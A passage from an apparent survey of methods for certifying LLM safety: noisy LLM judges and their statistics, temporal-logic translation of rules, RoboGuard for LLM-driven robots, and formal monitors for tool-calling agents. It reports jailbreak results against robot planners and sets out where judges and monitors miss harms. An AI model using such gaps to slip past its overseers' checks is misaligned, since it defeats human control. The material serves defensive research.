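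Suppose 10% of a model's replies are harmful, and the guardrail rejects 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. It then accepts 86.5% of all replies. The harmful replies it misses make up 1% of the total, or about 1.2% of what users see. Filtering has cut the harmful share substantially, but a certificate based on the guardrail's verdicts would put it at zero. The test prompts did include adversarial suffixes, but Kang and colleagues optimised these against the model that writes the replies, not against the guardrail. The tests therefore give little information about how well the guardrail resists attacks aimed at it, which a later section covers.

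### Correcting for a judge's errors

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, treat a judge as an instrument with measurable errors. People label a small sample of replies, and the judge labels the same ones. The comparison gives an estimate of the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. If r is the true rate of harmful replies, the judge flags TPR × r of all replies correctly and FPR × (1 − r) wrongly. Together these give

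**flagged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × r**

Suppose a judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05 flags 6% of 10,000 replies. The estimated share of harmful replies is then r = (0.06 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05), or about 1.2%. Roughly 118 replies were harmful, and the judge flagged 106 of them. The other 494 flags were false alarms.

To certify a model, the user chooses the highest acceptable failure rate, α, and the formula converts it into a flagged rate, α′. The model passes only if its observed flagged rate is below α′ by a safety margin, which is a multiple of the standard error

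√[ α′(1 − α′)/n_J + α² TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ ]

Here n_J is the number of replies that only the judge labelled, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless replies in the human-labelled sample. The three terms account for chance variation in the large sample and for errors in estimating TPR and FPR. With a multiple of 1.645, the chance of wrongly certifying a model is about 5%, and the approximation improves as the samples grow.

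The method works well when failures are common. Feng and colleagues ran simulations with α set at 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. A good judge made the test much more likely to pass a model that deserved to pass. They confirmed the pattern on datasets of toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot replies. Prediction-powered inference, another method that combines human and judge labels, usually passed deserving models even more often, but it does not show where the judge goes wrong.

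### Why rare catastrophes are out of reach

If the target is 1 failure in 1,000 with the same judge, the flagged rate at the limit is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.001 = 5.085%. A model that never fails would be flagged 5% of the time, so the test must detect a difference of 0.085 percentage points. With 1,000 harmless replies in the human-labelled sample, the standard error of the FPR alone is √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000), or about 0.7 points, which is eight times that difference. A model that never fails would therefore pass roughly one time in twenty, however many replies the judge labelled.

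People would have to label about 180,000 harmless replies to give that model even a 50% chance of passing. Without the judge, they could show the same thing at 95% confidence by reading about 3,000 randomly sampled replies from the model and finding no failures. For a target of one in a million, they would need about 180 billion labeled harmless replies with the judge, or 3 million sampled replies without it. Feng and colleagues derive the exact condition under which a judge beats human labels alone. For a model that really fails once in 2,000 replies, a judge with a TPR of 0.9 would meet that condition only if its FPR were below about 2 in 10,000. Feng and colleagues also warn that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare.

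People can remove the false alarms by reading every reply that the judge flags. If the judge screens 10,000 replies and people find that none of the flagged ones are harmful, the upper limit on the rate of harmful replies is 0.053% divided by the TPR, or 0.059% for a TPR of 0.9. At an FPR of 5%, they would have to read about 500 replies. To establish a limit of around one in a million, they would have to read over 265,000.

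But the TPR has to be right for the failure in question, and it is hard to measure for a rare catastrophe because there are few examples. A judge that catches 90% of ordinary harmful replies might catch only 10% of cases of subtle sabotage in a long program. The limit for sabotage would then be 0.53% instead of 0.059%, and no one could detect the difference from the sample. Rates measured on ordinary harms are therefore weak evidence about catastrophes, even after a correct statistical adjustment.

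### Certifying the judge

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) take a different approach in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. They prove a limit on the error rates of the judges themselves, which they fine-tuned from existing guardrail models. A low error rate on training data normally proves little, because the judge may have memorised the answers. PAC-Bayes theory uses the length of the shortest available description of what the judge learned to limit how much it can have memorised.

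They freeze the guardrail model and train only a small add-on, the adaptor, which they compress to a string of bits. Let ê be the judge's error rate on n training examples and e its true error rate. With 95% confidence,

kl(ê ‖ e) ≤ [c + ln((2 + √(2n))/0.05)] / n

where kl measures how far apart the two rates are, and c is about 0.69 times the length of the string, plus a small overhead. In the most compressed version, the adaptor for an 8-billion-parameter guardrail takes 80 bits: 2 for each of 32 layers and 16 for a shared scale. If that judge were wrong on 17% of 792 examples, the formula would limit its true error rate to about 36%. With 300,567 examples, the limit would be about 18%.

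The reported certificates are close to these figures. On BeaverTails, a set of about 300,000 labelled replies, the five guardrails had certified error rates of 17% to 23%. On Egida, a set of 792 jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), the rates were 36% to 40%. Standard fine-tuning produced more accurate judges, with test errors of about 14% on BeaverTails. However, its adaptors take between 0.8 and 28 million bits, so the theorem could not guarantee an error rate below 100%.

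A simpler alternative is to set aside some labelled examples and test the judge on them. Lamb and colleagues found that this gave tighter limits than their own method on the two smallest benchmarks once they held out about 10% of the data. On BeaverTails, they found that the two approaches gave limits within three points of each other. The main advantage of their method is that developers can train on all their labels when labels are scarce.

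The certificate assumes that the model writing the replies, its sampling settings, its system prompt and the mix of user prompts all stay the same between certification and use. The prompts can include adversarial ones if the certification sample contains them in the same proportion as in use. Any update to the model, including training it to satisfy the judge, requires a new calculation on newly labelled replies.

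The certified error rate also combines missed harms and false alarms, so a judge can have a valid certificate and still miss every harmful reply. If 10% of replies are harmful, a judge that accepts everything has a TPR of zero but an error rate of only 10%, well within a limit of 17%.

Suppose a model had the clean sample of 10,000 replies and a judge with a certified error rate of 17% on that model's output. The judge either flags a harmful reply or is wrong about it, so the two-term bound gives P(harm) ≤ 0.053% + 17%. Collecting more clean samples would lower only the first term.

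### How often judges agree

All these corrections need a true label for each reply, and people do not always agree on one. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two judges.

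Recent measurements vary widely. *Lumen-bench* (2026) and *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compare judges from different companies under a shared rubric. The second paper also compares a judge with a person, as do *IndicSafeEval* (2026), *Chain of Risk* (2026) and *MHSafeEval* (2026).

| Source | Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *Lumen-bench* | Three companies' judges, 607 replies | 0.78 |
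| *Single Canonical Prompts* | Two companies' judges, 250 replies | 0.67 |
| *Single Canonical Prompts* | Judge and one person, 185 replies | 0.86 |
| *IndicSafeEval* | Judge and native speakers with the same written policy, three Indian languages | 0.81–0.84 |
| *Chain of Risk* | Judges and three people, 80 examples | 0.71–0.74 |
| *MHSafeEval* | Judge and two experts, 100 counselling dialogues | 0.33–0.39 |

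Agreement looks higher as a raw percentage than as a kappa. The two judges with a kappa of 0.67 gave the same verdict on 95.2% of replies, but each flagged only about 8% of them, so judges who flagged that share at random would agree about 85% of the time. In the counselling dialogues, raw agreement was between 78% and 87%. High agreement also does not establish accuracy, because judges can share mistakes, as *Lumen-bench* cautions. People are an imperfect standard too, since in *Chain of Risk* they agreed with each other no better than the judges agreed with them.

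How often language-model judges agree depends heavily on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) gave six judges the same rubric and asked whether each reply was safe. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60 on violence and similar topics. It was −0.04, slightly worse than chance, on automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, although pairs of judges gave the same answer 74% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of these replies unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all, while GPT-4o mini rated them all safe.

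Rewording the advice without changing its substance could also change the verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave matching answers across paraphrases of the same reply 78% of the time. Vishnubhotla and colleagues checked its verdicts manually and found that it was better at detecting what a reply contained than what the reply left out, such as a warning. All six judges are much less capable than today's best models, which may be more consistent.

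These results raise a difficulty for learned specifications, because the judges agree least on "harmful advice". That was the example of a concept too broad to define by hand, where a learned definition would be most useful.

A longer rulebook does not necessarily make judges agree. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three language-model judges the complete OpenAI Model Spec, a public document on how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The judges rated 5,000 replies to prompts that forced a choice between two values. Claude 4 Sonnet rated 48% of the replies as problematic, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 36% each. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of replies, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. Agreement on everyday requests is probably higher, because these prompts were deliberately difficult.

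Most of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined came from different readings of the text, not from oversights. In one case, a user asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. The judge o3 ruled that the reply complied with the Model Spec because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet ruled that leaving out well-established theories violated the requirement to be factual. In another case, a model used a simplified example to explain how banks assess loans. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted this as educational, but o3 faulted it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice. No judge was consistently the strictest, so simply adjusting for strictness would not remove the differences.

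Some judges are stricter on average than others. In *SpecEval* (2025), which scores models against their developers' published guidelines, GPT-4.1 tended to be the strictest judge and Gemini 2.0 Flash the most lenient. Each also slightly favoured its own replies.

With several judges, the rule for combining their verdicts can matter more than the statistics. Zhang and colleagues looked at the prompts on which five OpenAI models differed most. By majority vote of the judges, all five models fell short of the Model Spec on 9.7% of these prompts, compared with 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough. A statistical certificate could be equally valid for either figure, so anyone relying on a certificate needs to know which judges and voting rule produced the labels.

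## Translating English requirements into temporal logic

Researchers can have a language model translate the written rule into a logical formula once, then use an ordinary verifier to check each output against it, instead of asking a judge for a verdict every time. They usually use a *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about order and time, because many rules for robots and other machines concern what must happen before, after or until something else.

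### Operators for order and time

The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for verifying programs. LTL treats a run of a system as an endless sequence of steps. Its basic terms, the atomic propositions, are statements such as "the alarm is sounding" that are either true or false at each step. Formulas combine them with the ordinary symbols for "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and with four temporal operators:

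| Operator | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| G p | always | p is true now and at every later step |
| F p | eventually | p is true now or at some later step |
| X p | next | p is true at the next step |
| p U q | until | q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that |

The operators can be nested. For example, GF p means that p is true infinitely often. An engineer might use it to require a robot to keep returning to its charger.

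Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces true-or-false propositions with thresholds on measured quantities, and adds time bounds to the operators. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, give this example:

F[0,1800] ((altitude > 3048) ∧ (speed ≥ 102.89))

A flight meets this formula if, at some moment in the next half hour, its altitude is above 10,000 feet while its speed is at least 200 knots. The formula uses seconds, metres and metres per second, so a translator has to convert the units as well as choose the operators.

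### An all-clear that never comes

Suppose a building's safety manual contains the sentence "After an alarm the robot must stay out of the stairwell until the all-clear." The translation needs three propositions: *alarm* (an alarm starts), *stairs* (the robot is in the stairwell) and *clear* (someone gives the all-clear). A direct translation is

**G(alarm → (¬stairs U clear))**

The part in the inner brackets requires an all-clear at some step, and no robot in the stairwell at any step before it. The arrow imposes this requirement only when an alarm starts, and the outer G applies the rule at every step of the run. If a translator left out the G, the formula would cover only an alarm at the first step, and any run that began without an alarm would satisfy it, whatever happened later.

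The operator U is a *strong until*, because it requires the awaited event to happen. *Weak until*, written W, also allows the wait to last forever:

p W q = (p U q) ∨ G p

In the following three runs, an alarm starts at step 2.

| Run | With strong until | With weak until |
|---|---|---|
| All-clear at step 5, robot enters at step 7 | Met | Met |
| Robot enters at step 3, all-clear at step 5 | Violated | Violated |
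| No all-clear ever, robot never enters | Violated | Met |

In the last run, the robot behaves correctly but violates the strong formula because nobody gives the all-clear. No controller can prevent this if the all-clear is someone else's job, so a verifier would report a counterexample for every possible robot. An engineer could get a proof by assuming in the world model that an all-clear follows every alarm. If the robot could send the all-clear itself, software that builds a controller from the strong formula might make it do so. The weak formula avoids these problems, but it accepts a robot that stays out of the stairwell forever because the all-clear system is broken, even if a patient upstairs is waiting for medicine.

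The English sentence does not settle which formula is right, and experts have chosen differently. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) use strong until for their "avoid until" pattern, and note that the matching pattern in a 1999 collection by Dwyer and colleagues uses weak until. The choice should depend partly on who controls the awaited event. One of Schön and colleagues' rules requires a mine rover that has detected gas to stay out of a certain place until it reaches the exit. Strong until makes sense there because the rover can and should drive to the exit.

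The sentence also leaves open how long the robot has to leave if it is already in the stairwell when the alarm starts. In that case, both formulas are violated immediately, unless the all-clear comes at the same step. Writing X before the inner brackets would give the robot one step to leave. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for handling one kind of ambiguity, in how the parts of a sentence attach to each other. The method produces several candidate formulas with plausibility scores. Most translators produce only one formula, so the user doesn't see that any of these choices were made.

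### From templates to language models

Early translators mostly accepted restricted English. In NASA's FRET, an engineer writes each requirement in a structured language, and the tool maps the parts of the requirement to temporal operators. Other tools sorted sentences into known patterns, such as "whenever p happens, q eventually follows", and filled in p and q. These methods are predictable, but *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) points out that engineers must first learn the template language and the cases it cannot handle.

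Researchers then trained neural networks on pairs of sentences and formulas. Some networks, such as DeepSTL (2022), were trained from scratch, while others were fine-tuned from pretrained language models. Most recent translators use large language models, either fine-tuned or prompted with a few examples.

In *nl2spec*, Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023) compared the three approaches on the same 36 sentences. They collected these by asking five experts for sentences that would be hard for a neural translator. A pattern-based tool translated one correctly, and a fine-tuned sequence model translated two. Their own system, nl2spec, prompted OpenAI's Codex and translated 16 on the first attempt.

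### Translations that a user can correct

Cosler and colleagues did not expect first attempts always to be right, and they designed nl2spec so that a user can repair a translation piece by piece. The process has four steps:

1. The tool gives the language model the sentence, a short description of LTL and two worked examples.
2. The model returns a formula and a dictionary of *sub-translations*, which pair phrases in the sentence with fragments of the formula.
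3. The tool repeats the query, three times in the experiments, and displays the most common answers with a confidence score based on the votes.
4. The user edits, deletes or adds sub-translations. The tool puts them into the next prompt, and the process repeats until the user approves the formula.

For "whenever a holds, b holds as well", the model wrote G(a ∧ b), which requires both to be true all the time. Changing the translation of "b holds as well" to "→ b" produced the correct formula, G(a → b). In the stairwell example, a user who wanted the weak reading could replace ¬stairs U clear with (¬stairs U clear) ∨ G ¬stairs.

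With at most three rounds of such edits, Cosler and colleagues raised the number of correct translations from 16 to 31 out of 36. But they could compare each result with the expert's formula, so they knew when a translation was wrong. The experiment shows that small edits can steer the model to a known answer, but not whether users without a correct formula to compare against would notice the errors. That depends on how well people read temporal formulas, which a later section covers.

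At least nine of the 36 sentences were ambiguous. One was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The expert meant that b must hold either immediately or one step later, while the model's formula required b exactly two steps later. Many readers would choose a third interpretation, that b must hold at both of the next two steps. Another sentence, "a holds until b holds or always a holds", can be bracketed in two ways, but the choice makes no difference because (a U b) ∨ G a and a U (b ∨ G a) both mean a W b.

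The experts' formulas were also sometimes wrong. One sentence requires a to hold always, with two steps allowed for recovery. The expert's formula, ¬G¬(a ∧ X a), is satisfied if a holds at just two consecutive steps in the run, so a correct translation would have been marked wrong.

### Placeholders and grammar

Translators for warehouse robots and traffic lights need different vocabularies but largely the same grammar. NL2TL, a 2023 system, therefore substitutes placeholders for the phrases that describe events before translating. The stairwell sentence might become "After prop_1 the robot must prop_2 until prop_3", which a small fine-tuned model translates as G(prop_1 → (prop_2 U prop_3)). NL2TL then restores the original phrases. Sentences from different fields look more alike with placeholders, so the model needs fewer training examples.

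NL2TL uses a general-purpose language model to insert the placeholders. In *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, English, Simon and colleagues (2025) found that such models sometimes rewrite the rest of the sentence too, and may drop a word like "eventually" that determines the formula. The models also struggle when two phrases refer to the same thing, as "the asset" and "it" do in "Redirect the asset near 24th avenue. Follow if it leaves there." English and colleagues instead trained BERT, a small language model, to label each word with the number of the proposition it belongs to, or 0 if it belongs to none. BERT cannot change the sentence because it only assigns labels. On sentences with 11 to 15 propositions, it labelled at least 95% correctly, compared with about 70% for GPT-4.

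Their second change was to *grammar-forced decoding*. A language model writes a formula one token at a time, giving each token in its vocabulary a score z and converting the scores into probabilities. English and colleagues run an LTL parser alongside the model to work out the set V of tokens that could legally come next. They set the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, so the probability of a legal token v becomes

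p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u), where the sum runs over the tokens u in V

The model's vocabulary has 32,182 tokens, but at most 20 are legal at any point. Suppose that after "prop_2" the model gives U a probability of 0.3, ∧ a probability of 0.2, and various illegal tokens the remaining 0.5. The mask removes the illegal tokens, which raises U to 0.6 and ∧ to 0.4. Training uses the same mask, so the model does not have to learn to avoid illegal tokens.

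Every finished formula is therefore grammatical, but it can still be wrong. In the example, the grammar also allows ∧, which would change "stay out until the all-clear" to "stay out and the all-clear is given". The grammar has no symbol for weak until, so the model can express that reading only with the longer formula that includes "or always".

With 2,000 training examples, the translator was correct on 99.9% of test sentences from CW, 99.8% from GLTL and 99.1% from Navigation, three datasets of robot commands. The datasets contain only 39, 188 and 142 different formulas, respectively, which makes these scores less impressive. When English and colleagues tested the translator on a dataset left out of training, accuracy was 63.2% on CW, 41.1% on GLTL and 21.2% on Navigation. The new domain explains only part of this drop, since the translator scored just 48% to 73% in the same experiment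 on datasets it had trained on. Only Navigation was clearly harder when it was left out of training.

### Units, durations and thresholds

Translating a requirement into STL can also involve arithmetic. If a model chooses the right operators but writes an altitude of 10,000 feet as 10,000 metres instead of 3,048, it has changed the requirement. ReasonSTL, which Ye and colleagues built on a language model with 4 billion parameters, uses ordinary programs for these calculations. The model works through the sentence and calls one of four tools when it needs to interpret a duration, convert a unit, evaluate an expression or find the difference between two times. It then assembles the results into a tree, with temporal operators at the branches and thresholds at the ends.

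During training, the model earns rewards for correct intermediate steps and a correct final formula. It earns nothing for steps after the first wrong one, and Ye and colleagues reduce the reward for every step if the final formula is wrong. This discourages reasoning that looks plausible but leads to the wrong formula.

Translation is difficult partly because English is ambiguous. "The temperature rises above 80 degrees" can mean either that the temperature is above 80 (a state) or that it crosses 80 from below (an event). If a fan must start whenever this happens, a formula for the event would not require the fan to start in a system that was already at 90 degrees when switched on.

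Ye and colleagues tested ReasonSTL on STL-Bench, their own collection of requirements from six engineering fields. They measured formula accuracy by automatically comparing each formula's signals, thresholds, time bounds and arrangement of operators with the expected answer. On the English requirements, ReasonSTL scored 51% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 26%. But when people judged whether the formulas preserved the intended meaning, on a sample of 100 English requirements, both models scored 53%. Opus had lost marks in the automatic comparison for harmless differences, such as different signal names or equivalent ways of writing the same formula. On about 200 requirements that people had written without templates, the two models scored 54% and 53%. ReasonSTL, the smaller model, therefore owed most of its advantage to matching the expected form, and both models got nearly half of the requirements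 wrong.

### Translators small enough for a robot

A robot in a mine may have to translate new instructions without a network connection. In November 2026, Schön and colleagues introduced translators that run on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer. They use a 421-million-parameter classifier that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text. For "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", the classifier decides whether the instruction contains a "visit" pattern and an "avoid" pattern, and which place goes with each. A fixed program then assembles the formula. Using patterns is an old idea, but the classifier recognises them much better than earlier methods did.

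The fastest version answers all the questions in a single pass, which took 0.87 seconds per instruction on the Raspberry Pi in one test. It can produce only formulas that its designers anticipated, and Schön and colleagues express this limit as

accuracy = P(E) × P(correct given E)

where E is the event that the catalogue of patterns can express the intended formula. In that test, the catalogue could express 99.4% of the intended formulas and accuracy was 80.0%, so most errors came from choosing the wrong answers.

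When the catalogue lacks the intended formula, the translator still produces a well-formed formula, without any warning that it is the wrong one. For example, the catalogue's only pattern for the stairwell sentence uses strong until, so a robot with this catalogue could never produce the weak reading. A slower version of the translator avoids this restriction by building the formula one level at a time. It chooses an operator or proposition for each open position, and weak until is one of the options.

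### How accurate translators are now

Published accuracies are hard to compare because researchers use different standards. An exact match requires the same formula as the reference, apart from trivial differences. Logical equivalence requires only that the same runs satisfy both formulas, which a program can decide for LTL if both use the same propositions. When the propositions have different names, a person or model has to judge whether they mean the same thing. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) uses a language model as the judge, so the judge's errors can affect the measured accuracy.

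Newcomb and Ochoa's results show how much the standard for judging formulas matters. They gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, and checked all 450 formulas by hand. GPT-5.2 was the most accurate, with 83% correct on the first attempt, but also the least consistent. Any two of its answers to the same requirement had the same structure only 37% of the time, though many differed in form but not in meaning.

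| Source | Standard | Test set | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Exact match | STL-Bench, English | ReasonSTL 51%, Claude Opus 4.7 26% |
| Ye and colleagues | Meaning, judged by people | 100 requirements from the same set | Both 53% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | Meaning, judged by people | 15 real requirements | 63%–83% across six models |
| Schön and colleagues | Logical equivalence | Open APs, 678 robot instructions | Claude Opus 5.5 91.0%, GPT-6 Astra 88.5%, local translator 80.0% |
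| Schön and colleagues | Logical equivalence | Mine Rover, 599 commands | 97.2%, 96.2%, 95.4% |
| Schön and colleagues | Logical equivalence, with formula structures absent from the local translator's training | Unseen Patterns, 1,992 sentences | 74.0%, 73.3%, 66.3% |
| English and colleagues | Accuracy on a dataset left out of training | CW, GLTL, Navigation | 63.2%, 41.1%, 21.2% |

The November 2026 figures are the most relevant to current models, although GPT-6 Astra ran with low reasoning effort and might do better with more. The Open APs instructions come from work on translators with statistical guarantees of correctness, which a later section covers. Accuracy is highest for the mine rover, where commands combine a few known patterns, and much lower where formulas nest in unfamiliar ways.

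Even 91% accuracy is low for a safety specification, which usually contains many rules. If errors were independent, a translator with that accuracy would get all 20 rules in a 20-rule specification right about 15% of the time. At 97.2% accuracy, it would do so about 57% of the time.

The kind of error also matters, because a proof does not expose a formula that is too weak. Newcomb and Ochoa found 23 formulas that could be true even when the system broke the requirement. The hardest requirement in their test allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and the models translated it correctly only 17% of the time. A typical wrong answer was "if neither condition holds, the override is permitted". This does not restrict the override when a condition holds, so a system that also allowed it at the forbidden times would satisfy the formula.

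### RoboGuard

A robot guided by a language model needs rules specific to its current surroundings, and its designer cannot write these in advance. "Do not harm people" might mean avoiding one corridor now and another a minute later. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey et al., 2025) presents RoboGuard, which translates general rules like this one into LTL while the robot is working.

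One language model, the planner, turns the user's instructions into a list of commands, such as "go to region 3" or "inspect the door". RoboGuard checks this list before the robot acts on it. The designer gives RoboGuard general rules in English and a description of the robot's commands. The main experiments used three rules: respect privacy, do not harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas. The robot supplies a map of the regions and objects it has found so far.

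A second language model reads the rules and the map, reasons step by step, and writes LTL formulas that apply the rules to the current surroundings. If there is a person near region 1, it might write G ¬goto(region_1). This model is not given the user's instructions, so a malicious user cannot prompt it directly. In one demonstration, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore. Once the robot had detected a person, the model wrote a formula that prevented the robot from driving to the person's location.

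The last stage, *control synthesis*, joins all the formulas into one specification, φ_safe, and converts it into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states. The automaton reads the plan one command at a time and ends in either an accepting or a rejecting state. If it accepts, the robot carries out the plan. Otherwise RoboGuard replaces the plan with one that satisfies φ_safe. Ravichandran and colleagues describe this step as following the original plan as far as safety allows, but the algorithm they print is simpler and returns either the whole plan unchanged or φ_safe alone.

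RoboGuard was tested on seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an emergency exit and driving into a person. Each behaviour was phrased ten ways, and the resulting 70 prompts were each run in three randomised simulated environments, giving 210 trials per prompting method. Both the planner and the protected model were versions of GPT-4o. With adversarial prompts optimised against the planner, the robot carried out the harmful behaviour in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. When the adversary could also see RoboGuard's internal state, the rate with RoboGuard was 5.2%. RoboGuard did not interfere with any of ten harmless tasks, although these were simple requests such as "Inspect the plant."

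On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful prompts, and without it all of the adversarial versions succeeded. With only 35 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence. Ravichandran and colleagues also note that their simulated scenes were harder than the real ones.

The paper proves that control synthesis always returns a plan that is safe "as determined by the safety specifications", whatever plan the language model proposes. This makes the first term of the two-term bound zero, provided that the map is accurate and the robot executes its commands correctly. The theorem does not cover the step from "do not harm people" to a list of forbidden commands, and Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the failures in their tests to this step. For instance, the protected model sometimes missed rules that involved timing or required it to recognise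 that a hammer can be a weapon. When they removed the model's step-by-step reasoning, the rate of harmful behaviour in the office environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, even though the theorem still held.

The choice of propositions is another weak point, because RoboGuard's formulas refer to commands rather than positions. The "go to" command finds its own route, so a formula that forbids going to the stairwell does not by itself forbid going to the roof through the stairwell. The "inspect" command also drives the robot to the object. The protected model's formulas have to cover such cases by forbidding those commands too.

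The all-clear is not one of the robot's commands either, so RoboGuard could not use the stairwell formula as written. If the map recorded the alarm, the protected model could write G ¬goto(stairwell) while the alarm lasted and drop the formula afterwards. The language model would then decide when the rule ends, and the theorem does not cover that decision.

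## Turning written policies into formal rules for AI agents

RoboGuard generates new formulas while the robot is working, so nobody can read them before they take effect. A company that uses an AI agent for customer service can have its formulas checked in advance, because its rules already exist in a policy document that rarely changes. A language model can translate the document once, people can correct the translation, and software can then enforce the result in every conversation.

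An agent here is a language model that acts by calling *tools*, which are programs that do things like look up a booking, send an email or pay a refund. Tool calls suit formal rules because each one has a name and a list of arguments, so a program can identify Cancel-Resv(RES123) as a cancellation without using a neural network. But these rules cover only tool calls, so they don't catch an agent that gives a customer dangerous advice without calling a tool.

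### From an airline policy to a blocked call

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from τ²-bench, which tests agents on serving simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The English rule is "Check flown status before cancelling," which means that an agent may cancel a reservation only if the passenger has not yet flown any part of it.

Translation begins with a vocabulary, most of which comes from the definitions of the agent's tools. The airline agent, for example, has a tool called Cancel-Resv and another called No-Flown, which takes a reservation number and returns true if no flight on it has been flown. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) generate the vocabulary automatically from such definitions, so a program can reject any draft rule that mentions a nonexistent tool or field.

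A language model then writes rules over this vocabulary. For the flown-status rule, the result is

**∀c : Cancel-Resv. ∃c′ : No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.result = true**

Every call c that cancels a reservation must come after a call c′ to No-Flown that used the same reservation number (rid) and returned true. The symbol ≺ means "came before".

Next, programs check the rules for conflicts, because two rules that each look sensible can together forbid something the company needs. For example, if another rule barred the agent from calling No-Flown, no cancellation could go through. Mondl and colleagues write their rules in Cedar, an open-source access-control language from Amazon Web Services, because its analysis tools can find both such conflicts and vacuous rules.

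People then review what is left. He and colleagues went through each policy clause by clause to check that every rule about changing data that a monitor could enforce from the record of tool calls had at least one formula.

Finally, a monitor sits between the agent and its tools and evaluates the formulas before each call runs. Suppose a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123:

| Proposed call | Monitor's decision |
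|---|---|
| Get-Resv(RES123) | Allow |
| Cancel-Resv(RES123) | Block, because there is no earlier No-Flown call for RES123 |
| No-Flown(RES123), which returns true | Allow |
| Cancel-Resv(RES123) | Allow |

The formula permits the cancellation only if the agent has checked that same reservation and the result was true. But a true result remains valid indefinitely, so if the agent made the check before take-off and the customer returned to the same conversation after landing, the formula would still permit the cancellation. The refund formula also permits more than the airline would want. The policy requires the refund amount to derive from the reservation, but the formula requires only that the amount depend on data from a lookup of that reservation. A refund of twice the fare would meet this condition, so another rule would have to cap the amount.

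### Monitors that contain no language model

The monitor in SOTERIA is ordinary software, and He and colleagues combine it with planning. Before acting, the agent writes a plan in a small programming language, and the Dafny verifier checks that every path through the plan follows the rules. One example plan looks up RES123, confirms that the customer booked less than 24 hours ago and cancels the booking. Dafny rejects it before any tool runs, because the plan never checks the flown status.

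Planning also helps check rules about future actions. One rule requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. When the agent writes the file, a monitor with access only to past calls cannot determine whether the agent will read it back, but a verifier can check that the plan includes that step.

He et al. ran 207 tasks with four language models and recorded no violations. This result follows from the design, because the monitor blocks any call that breaks the formulas encoding the rules, and the score counts breaches of the same formulas. A language model drafted the formulas, and the team spent a few hours per benchmark checking and correcting them. The final sets contained 24, 33 and 41 formulas. The team made some of the corrections while auditing the results, fixing wrongly encoded rules and adding missing ones.

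The task results are more informative, since the design did not ensure them. With Claude Opus 4.6, the guarded agent completed 88% of airline tasks and 90% of shop tasks. Without the guardrail, it completed 64% and 54%, even counting tasks in which it broke a rule. Most of this gain probably comes from the plans, which also raised the cost of an airline task from about 32 to 80 cents. A third benchmark had 43 long tasks involving files and documents. The guarded agent completed 19% of them. The unguarded agent completed 30%, but it broke a rule in more than half of the tasks it completed.

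Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, apply formal proof to the monitor itself. Their policies contain permits, requirements and prohibitions, and the monitor allows a call only if

**(some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition holds) ∧ (every relevant rule evaluates without error)**

The last condition matters when data is missing. Suppose a rule allows an exchange if the order is *not* already closed. A poorly written program might treat an order with no recorded status as "not closed" and allow the exchange. LEANGUARD treats the missing status as an error and refuses the exchange.

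Its rules can use temporal operators that refer to the past, such as "once" (a matching event happened earlier) and "since" (a condition has held ever since some event). Each operator can have a time limit, which would fix the flown-status check that never expires. Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean that, for every possible history, the program that evaluates these rules gives the answer the logic prescribes. The theorem covers the evaluator, so it would hold even if the rules were badly chosen. A language model drafted the 45 rules used on τ²-bench, and the team reviewed and corrected them by hand.

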